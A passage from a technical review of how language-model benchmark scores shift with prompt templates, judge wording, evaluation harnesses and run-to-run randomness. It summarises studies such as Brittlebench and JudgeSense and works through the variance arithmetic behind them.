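| OpenbookQA | Four open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
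| GPQA Diamond | Four open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None | – | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An average of 0.92 would result if two neighbouring models swapped places in about four out of ten pairs of templates and no other ranks changed. The judge made the rankings of the four open models more stable on all three multiple-choice tests, but ρ still reached only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The higher figures in the last column are due in large part to the choice of models. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the commercial models scored 94% to 96% and the open ones 83% to 90%, so a change of template could hardly move a model from one group to the other. An evaluator choosing among the four open models would get much less reassurance from the GPQA Diamond results.

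The multiple-choice comparison also changes both the form of the answer and how it is scored. Rule-based scoring took the answer from the probabilities of the options, while the judge marked text that the model had written. Hua and colleagues did not test letting the model write a reply and then extracting the letter with a text pattern. Their results therefore don't show whether stability on these tests requires a judge, or whether a written answer and a well-designed text pattern would be enough.

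The age of the models is a weaker explanation for the difference. Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models, and those scores also varied less with the judge. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 percentage points and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For the first version of Mistral-7B, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0 percentage points.

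### Why mathematics scores were already stable

On MATH, rule-based scoring gave almost the same rank correlation as the judge, and accuracy varied similarly little with both. The rule extracts the final answer from its LaTeX box, then uses algebra software to simplify it and check whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. If the reference is 1/2, a model can write 0.5 or 2/4 and still earn the point.

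Hua and colleagues concluded that well-designed rules can be as stable as a language-model judge. Their argument therefore applies specifically to scoring that cannot recognise the same answer in another form, whether or not a language model does the scoring. A program can apply precise rules to decide whether two mathematical expressions are equal, but no comparable procedure exists for two descriptions of why a character left home.

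The MATH prompts also varied less than the multiple-choice ones. The templates changed short labels around each problem, such as "Task:" or "Solution:", and the solved examples before it. None specified a new answer format, and the solved examples presumably showed the model which format to use. The rule had fewer kinds of reply to handle, so the algebra software may explain only part of the result.

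### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues asked three students to mark answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked 600 replies from one model, covering 50 questions each asked with all 12 templates. They marked Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1 mini on the others.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

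κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, and perfect agreement gives 1. Two markers who each pass 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), but their κ would be 0. The κ between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92 overall, although only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The judge therefore didn't make the scores look stable simply by accepting wrong answers.

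The students' marks also show that Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the sampled questions. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Gemma-2 therefore got nearly half of the sampled GPQA Diamond questions right with some templates and wrong with others, although Hua and colleagues took the results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

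A model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 14% of them are unstable, as in the ARC-Challenge sample. If the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of these 140 questions right with any given template, the standard deviation of its total score across templates is √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.9 questions. That is 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 0.5 points the study measured for Gemma-2. We would therefore expect a standard deviation this small even if the template affected one answer in seven.

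For GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, with 48% of them unstable, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A shift of that size can reorder models with similar scores, which may be why the rank correlation for the open models was no higher than 0.50 even with the judge.

With 50 questions per benchmark, the 52% for GPQA Diamond has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The students also had to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, so some apparent changes may come from unclear replies. But a model that switched between two wrong answers would count as stable. As with the worst case over 20 rewordings, the share of questions with at least one change tends to grow with the number of templates.

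The questions stayed the same, so these results apply to sensitivity to templates and may not hold when the question itself changes. Thakur and colleagues had a language model grade the replies to their reworded questions, so rigid answer matching can't explain the drift they found. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also found variation in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although they checked answer letters and ran each prompt only once.

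### Model judges are sensitive to wording too

A model judge needs its own prompt, and rewording that prompt can change its verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five judge models: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. For each judging task, they used an original prompt and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus. For instance, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and a paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend".

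The study covers 12 datasets and 33 combinations of dataset and judging task. Testing each combination with five models and five wordings gives 825 conditions. Some tasks require a yes or no, while others use a scale from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. The researchers set the temperature close to zero and first ran the judges five times with unchanged prompts. Those runs agreed closely, with a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two sets of verdicts) of 0.89.

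The study's table of results by task gives an average κ of 0.40 across the five wordings, but its text gives 0.24. The table below shows the averages for the five judge models.

| Judging task | Verdict | κ across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct, given the reference answer? | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| Does the reply contain the same information as the reference? | 1–5 | 0.39 |
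| Is a reply in a dialogue specific, interesting, understandable or good? | Yes or no | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| How good is an open-ended response? | 1–10 | 0.28 |

When the researchers had ten people rate examples using the same sets of instructions, the people's κ was 0.80. The judges were much less consistent than people when the instructions changed.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the study defines a paraphrase. The original prompt for judging open-ended responses lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. One alternative lists coherence, informativeness and the user's needs, and another emphasizes accuracy and completeness. A careful human could give different ratings under these instructions. Fleiss' κ also counts a change from 4 to 5 as complete disagreement, the same as a change from 1 to 5.

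Comparing an answer with a reference is the task closest to what Hua and colleagues' judge did. On that task, κ ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, so the effect of wording depended heavily on the judge. But these judges rated correctness on a five-point scale, while Hua and colleagues asked their judge only whether the answer matched the reference. On the yes-or-no tasks, which had no reference answer, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases.

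Rewording the judge's prompt could also change which model came first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each of the five wordings and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. For one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. For the correctness of SQuAD answers, τ averaged 0.18, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. The judges' individual verdicts had been more consistent on correctness than on open-ended quality, so the ranking was probably unstable because the four models were nearly tied. Each ranking used only 100 examples per task, averaged over three samples, and a few changed ratings could reorder models that close.

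In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) responded directly to Hua and colleagues by measuring how sensitive the judge itself is to prompt wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the instructions. For example, one pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", with yes or no as the only permitted answers. They also repeated unchanged prompts to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

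On these yes-or-no questions about facts, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond that inconsistency. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the reduction was 18.1 points. The reduction shrank to 7.4 points when the ratings were grouped into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), so most of the extra instability came from having five possible ratings. The figures exclude OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions asked for the same judgement. In a much smaller test reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one GPT judge preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and another did so on seven.

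None of these results invalidates the comparison between rules and a judge. Hua and colleagues kept the judging prompt the same across the 12 templates for each benchmark, so changes in its wording did not affect their results. Random errors by the judge would generally have added variation to the scores. When the team replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, average accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini itself, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it was the judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was.

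A judge model may also be sensitive to how its instructions are worded, so using one is not a complete remedy. Hua and colleagues changed the judge model but did not report rewording its instructions. Two evaluators who give the same judge different instructions could publish different scores for identical replies. If rewording changed 6% of the verdicts, the score could move by up to 6 points when all the changes went in the same direction, or stay the same when they cancelled out.

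### Differences between test set-ups

Published scores can also differ because evaluators use different prompts, settings and software. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, compares how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond. The system message in the table is a general instruction placed before the question.

| Library | Requested reply | System message | Default temperature |
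|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Step-by-step reasoning | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step reasoning, then "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The letter of the chosen option | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a difference of 6 percentage points is about 12 questions. Epoch AI said the differences were not statistically significant because the benchmark is so small, and it saw variation in the same range even with a single implementation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range without that qualification.

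Harnesses for GPQA Diamond typically find the answer with a text pattern, according to Epoch AI. The gpt-oss result therefore suggests that rule-based scoring can be fairly stable when a recent model writes out its answer and the pattern allows for different formats. A test this small could still miss a real difference of a few points.

The software around a model, called the harness, matters more when the model works as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of answering one question. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes real software bugs using instructions and tools supplied by the harness. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Unlike a new scoring rule, new tools can change what the agent can do, so a higher score with a better harness may be a real improvement in the whole system, even though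 the model is the same.

For open models, the largest differences came from the companies that host them. Epoch AI accessed the same models through several providers and ran GPQA Diamond four times with each. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut answers off early. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so the low scores partly measure how often it received a usable reply. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

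Settings can also get lost between services. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason did not reach Bedrock correctly, and performance was the same at all three reasoning levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated users.

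These problems do not make every published score unreliable. In a separate comparison of frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA results closely matched its standardised runs. GPQA is also becoming less useful for detecting differences caused by the test set-up. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes it as clearly saturated, so the best models have little room to score higher with a better set-up.

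## How much of the variation comes from wording rather than difficulty or chance?

Even with correct grading, a model's scores vary for three reasons. Some items are harder than others, some wordings work better than others, and the model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty. They ran each prompt once, so measuring the effect of chance requires studies that repeat the same prompt.

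### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench arranges a model's marks in a grid, like the earlier table of four items in four wordings. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. For marks of 0 and 1 with mean p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and zero when all of them are.

Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets item i right, and p the average of these shares. The grid then contains two kinds of variance:

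variance of item means = mean(pᵢ²) − p²

mean variance within items = mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = p − mean(pᵢ²)

When the two are added, mean(pᵢ²) cancels and p − p² remains. That is p(1 − p), the variance of the whole grid, so

total variance = variance of item means + mean variance within items

The variance of item means is high if the model gets some items right and others wrong whatever the wording. The variance within items is high if the model gets the same item right in some wordings and wrong in others. In the four-item example, the calculation looks like this:

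| Item | Marks | Share right (pᵢ) | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | **0.5625** | **0.109** |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. Of this, 0.109 is within items and the remaining 0.137 is between items. The brittleness score is the within-item share, 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%.

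To score a model across several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the within-item variances by the sum of the total variances. This gives more weight to benchmarks where the model gets about half the items right than to those where it gets nearly all of them right.

### Fifteen changes to eight benchmarks

The study used 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos, drop common function words, merge or split words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of extra spaces.
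- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text.
- Additions give the model a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, change the sentence structure or reword the question freely.

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logic) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). The other two are HumanEval, which requires working code, and GSM8K. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, in more than 1,800 runs.

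A perturbation counted as preserving meaning if the reference answer stayed correct and the question still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes (typos, dropped words, merged words and split words) and found five failures, or 0.2%, including a damaged "greater than" and a missing "of" in a statement about quantities.

Three experts also checked a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. But if GPT-5 passed almost everything in that sample too, the experts must have considered most of the other 6% damaged. The real failure rate for these four changes could then be nearer 6% than 0.2%, and damaged questions would explain part of the loss in accuracy.

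For each group, the table shows the drop in percentage points under the most harmful perturbation. The results are for the six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
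| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, including those of the two commercial models. Paraphrases lowered scores by about one point or less for every model except GPT-5, far less than the 7.7-point drop that Kostić and colleagues found on MMLU when they substituted synonyms. They also substituted synonyms in the answer options, which may explain the larger drop. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases also did little harm because language models tend to standardise the text they rewrite, which may make it easier for other models to process.

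On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the altered words into their code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the code did not run even when its logic was right. On GSM8K, padding reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while additions raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%.

### What the drops and rankings mean

The figures in the last column average the worst result from each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Averaged over all 15 perturbations, the drops are about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same on this measure, although their drops in the table are 5.1 and 11.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B did very badly with two perturbations, quotation marks and a persona, and slightly better than usual with paraphrases.

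The perturbations are also more severe than most people's typing errors. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo. Predicting how well a model performs with ordinary users would require a milder setting.

Some of the largest drops probably come from replies that the harness couldn't parse. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% when the researchers added quotation marks. Random guessing would score 20% to 25% on most of these tests. The harness accepted only a letter inside a specified answer tag, so a score this far below chance suggests that many replies lacked the tag.

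GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points with every perturbation except padding. Even adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points, had this effect. GPT-5's paraphrasing loss was very uneven across benchmarks. When the researchers estimated how much it depended on the choice of benchmarks, the interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and scored below Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, even before the prompts were changed, so these results are weak evidence about GPT-5 at full strength.

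A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but one swap between two models is enough to count as a change, so rank correlations are more informative. Without solved examples, Spearman's ρ averaged 0.63 for line breaks, 0.67 for quotation marks, and between 0.80 and 0.91 for the other 13 perturbations. For comparison, ρ would be 0.83 if the first and second models swapped places, as did the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth. Most perturbations therefore reordered models that were close together, such as the two 70B Llama models, whose original averages were 1.7 points apart. Solved examples made the order more stable, with correlations above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 perturbations.

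### Why a brittleness score can rise without more instability

Within-item variance made up roughly half of the total variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the brittleness score is a share of total variance, so it also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty for each model.

Suppose two models each take a 100-item test, and each gets 20 items right in half of the wordings. Of the other 80 items, the weaker model gets 50 right and 30 wrong in every wording. The stronger model gets all 80 right in every wording.

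| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Unstable items | 20 | 20 |
| Variance within items | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total variance | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brittleness score | 21% | 56% |

The stronger model gives more right answers and is no more sensitive to wording. Wording accounts for a larger share of its variation only because it has no items left that it always gets wrong. A comparison of models should therefore include the within-item variance, or the number of unstable items, alongside that share.

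A large share of variance within items can also come from guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options has the same 25% chance on every item, so over many wordings nearly all of its variance lies within items. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance lay within items. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that models have reached similar competence and robustness now distinguishes them. That may hold for MMLU, but smaller models may well be guessing on many of GPQA's graduate-level questions. The calculation is also done separately for each model, so by itself it doesn't measure what distinguishes one model from another.

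Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of perturbations would raise every brittleness score. The scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same set.

### Wording or chance

Running each prompt only once also makes it impossible to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model gets an item right in six of ten wordings. It may reliably succeed with those six and fail with the other four, or it may have a 60% chance of success with any wording. Either could produce the same score, but rewording the question would help only in the first case.

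With repeated runs of each wording, the variance splits into three parts:

total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of an item + variance between runs of a wording

For example, an evaluator runs two wordings of one item ten times each, and the model gets eight right with one and four right with the other. The success rates are 0.8 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.6. The variance between wordings is the average squared distance from that mean, 0.2² = 0.04. The variance between runs of the same wording is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. These add up to 0.24, the variance of all 20 results, so five sixths of the variance comes from chance. The 0.04 slightly overstates the effect of wording, because two sets of ten runs would usually differ by chance even if the wordings were equally good.

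Romanou and colleagues derive this three-part version but assume that variance between runs is negligible. They set Claude's temperature to zero, which removes most of the sampling randomness, but commercial services can still return different answers to the same prompt. They therefore describe their within-item variance as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. They asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals were true or false. They repeated the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis and compared the answers with the published findings.

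| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Answer changed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer in 2025. About half of those were wrong every time, so they were consistent errors. The answers changed for 13.2% of the hypotheses, and for some they split evenly, five true and five false, according to an interview in The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. These changes were not visible in the average accuracy, which stayed between 78% and 81% in all ten rounds in 2025.

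These figures allow an estimate of the score Brittlebench's formula would give if someone mistook the ten identical prompts for ten wordings. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An item whose answer changed has a variance of at least 0.09 (one answer differs from the other nine) and at most 0.25 (an even split). With 13.2% of such items, the variance within items is between 0.012 and 0.033. Dividing this by the total variance gives a brittleness score between 7% and 21% with no change in wording.

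That is close enough to the scores of just over 25% for commercial models to be a concern. It doesn't show that chance explains most of those scores, because the task was different and people who use ChatGPT can't normally set its temperature to zero. Most of ChatGPT's answers were consistent, but it tended to call hypotheses true and was right about only 16.4% of the unsupported ones, so it was probably repeating the same bias on many of them.

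Other researchers have repeated prompts more often or over longer periods. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran identical inputs 50 times on five kinds of finance and accounting task. Thomas, Romasanta and Priego (2026), in *Jagged competencies*, gave three models the same prompts over fifteen weeks and found that consistency differed significantly across models. Repeating prompts over weeks also picks up changes a company makes to its service, which ten runs in one afternoon would miss.

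### Measures that use the answers themselves

The brittleness score uses only right and wrong marks, so an item that the model always gets wrong counts as stable even if the wrong answer keeps changing. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that under one kind of perturbation, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong answers, though Qwen may also have corrected more of its errors.

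Errica and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for classification tasks that use the answers themselves. Let q(a) be the average probability that the model gives answer a over all wordings of an item, or simply the share of wordings in which it chooses a. With K possible answers,

sensitivity = −Σ q(a) log q(a) / log K

This is the entropy of the answers, scaled to run from 0, if the model always gives the same answer, to 1, if it gives all K answers equally often. If the model chose 75, 22, 23 and 75 for item D in the earlier example, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sensitivity is 0.75. Like an invariance test, this measure needs no reference answers.

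Their other measure, which they call consistency, compares two different items with the same correct label. If q and q′ are the answer shares for the two items,

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |q(a) − q′(a)|

Suppose two film reviews are both positive. If, over many prompts, the model calls one positive 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time, its consistency is 0.7. This measure compares different inputs in the same category rather than different wordings of the same question. It works for categories such as "positive" but not for ordinary multiple-choice letters, because two questions whose answer is B have nothing else in common.

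For longer written replies, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) proposed a prompt sensitivity index, POSIX. The model first writes a reply to each of N equivalent prompts. The index then measures how much the probability of each reply changes when one of the other prompts takes the place of its own. If yⱼ is the reply to prompt xⱼ and Lⱼ is its length in tokens,

POSIX = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 / Lⱼ) |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

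where the sum covers every pair of different prompts i and j. The result is then averaged over many sets of prompts. Suppose there are two prompts and both replies have two tokens. The reply to prompt 1 has a probability of 0.4 after its own prompt and 0.1 after the other, which contributes ln(4) / 2 = 0.69. The reply to prompt 2 has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, which contributes ln(2) / 2 = 0.35. The index is their average, 0.52.

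POSIX can detect that a model has become less confident even if its reply hasn't changed. Because it uses probabilities instead of sampled answers, it also avoids much of the noise from repeated runs. But the index rises even when a prompt only makes the model write "fifty" instead of "50", and it requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

### Flips behind a stable average

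In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated runs to separate the effect of a prompt change from chance, testing newer models than Brittlebench covers. They put irrelevant text, usually about 10,000 tokens of meaningless strings of letters, before the unchanged questions. They sampled up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts twice each.

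For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the success rate without the added text from the success rate with it. The average of these differences is the net change in accuracy. The average of their absolute values, which they call instability, counts gains and losses alike. Chance inflates instability, because two sets of 20 runs differ a little even if the text has no effect. To correct for this, they simulated comparisons in which both sets came from the runs without added text, and subtracted the average simulated instability from the measured one. The table gives their results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

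| Model | Net change in accuracy | Instability | Expected from chance | Instability after correction | Drop on the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |

Chance accounts for 31% to 48% of the uncorrected instability in these five models, even with 20 runs on each side. The remaining instability is still far larger than the net change for most of them, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the drop on the worst tenth of questions reached 53.2 points after correcting for chance, while overall accuracy fell by only 3 points.

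These figures may understate the instability, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. If five of the texts helped on a question and five hurt, the question could appear stable.

On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged 0.00, so the questions affected in one model were no guide to those affected in another. The correlation between two halves of one model's runs averaged 0.73, so the changes were repeatable for a given model and not just noise. Thakur and colleagues had found that the kinds of rewording that do most damage are broadly the same across models. Developers may therefore be able to use results from other models to predict which kinds of rewording are risky but, on this evidence, not which questions will fail. Results were somewhat more likely to change, in either direction, on questions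 where a model was already uncertain, but not on ambiguous questions.

Reasoning reduced this instability. Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut corrected instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the drop on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 was also much more stable at its lowest reasoning setting than with no reasoning, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst drops any further. At the high setting, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

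In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. With typos, dropped words and extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points without it and 2.38 points with it, about 15% less. One likely reason is that typos damage the question itself, whereas irrelevant text leaves it intact. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the reasoning, it gave slightly lower ratings if the question contained errors. Another possible reason is that their standard multiple-choice prompt already told models to analyse the question before answering. If they also used that prompt in the condition without step-by-step reasoning, the two conditions may not have differed much.

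### Can training make a model less sensitive?

Ordinary training does not seem to remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5% for Google's Gemma 4 12B, but instability rose from 6.7 to 8.4 points and the drop on the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7. Qwen3.5 9B also became less stable. For these models, the researchers used the probability of the correct letter instead of repeated runs. Later training may push those probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which would make a change of answer register as a larger shift, so the comparison may overstate the increase in instability.

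Sadrieh (2026) tested training methods designed to reduce sensitivity to prompt wording in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. He trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, most with several prompt templates, and tested them on 11 unseen datasets. His main measure is the variance of a model's score on one example across templates, averaged over the examples the model solved with at least one template. This is close to Brittlebench's within-item variance, except that Brittlebench divides by the total variance.

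Sadrieh argues that comparing the best and worst templates for a whole dataset hides most of the variation. He takes the gap between each example's best and worst scores over all templates, averages these gaps, and compares the result with the gap between the best and worst templates for the whole dataset. In the table of four items in four wordings, the gap is 0 for A and D and 1 for B and C, an average of 0.5. The best and worst wordings overall differ by 0.25, so half of the variation is specific to particular combinations of item and wording. In Sadrieh's experiments, this share averaged 54%, so no template would have suited all examples. Some of that 54% may be arbitrary, since a model that answered each prompt at random would also appear to have a different best template for every example.

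The simplest remedy is to train on several templates per dataset in random order. This gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models but did not reliably reduce the variance. Sadrieh traced part of the difficulty to conflicts between templates during training, which adjusts each parameter up or down after every batch of examples. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two templates produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments reduced their size by about a fifth.

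His own methods resolve these conflicts before each update. One of them, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest adjustments, finds the direction with the greater total weight for each parameter, and averages only the adjustments from templates that agree with that direction. On the two smallest models, the methods roughly halved the variance across templates. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model.

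The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters to save computing power. He suspects that this shortcut, rather than the models' size, is the reason. Another method, which penalises a model for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts, worked best on one of the larger models, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template.

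Lower variance did not always mean better answers. Sadrieh looked at six of the least stable examples from a test of cause and effect. After training with Prompt-TIES, the small Llama model answered four of them the same way with every template, but its answer to one of those four was wrong every time.

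## Does a model know a fact if its answer depends on how it is asked?

To find out whether a model knows a fact, an evaluator has to ask about it in several ways and check whether the answers are right and whether they agree.

For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) built an early test of this kind, ParaRel, from fill-in-the-blank sentences that express the same relation in different words. In an invented example, a model completes "Dante was born in ___" and "Dante's place of birth is ___". A model that answers Rome both times is consistent but wrong, since Dante was born in Florence. One that answers Florence and then Rome can produce the right answer, but not reliably. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT and similar models were often inconsistent. Two researchers at the University of Waterloo later ran a comparable test with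 full questions.

### Four ways to ask GPT-3 whether something is true

Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, collected 1,268 statements from Wikipedia, studies of conspiracy theories and GPT-3 itself. They sorted them into facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction. Then they put each statement to a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 with four prompts:

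- The plain prompt gives the statement and asks, "Is this true?"
- The real-world prompt asks, "Is this true in the real world?"
- The science prompt addresses the model as "a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge" and asks whether it thinks the statement is true.
- The "I think" prompt puts "I think" before the statement and asks, "Do you think I am right?"

For each prompt, GPT-3 gave a forced answer, limited to the token for yes or no, and a free reply of a few sentences. About half of the statements had a known truth value. The table shows how many of the forced answers were wrong.

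| Category | Statements with a known truth value | Plain | Real world | Science | "I think" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
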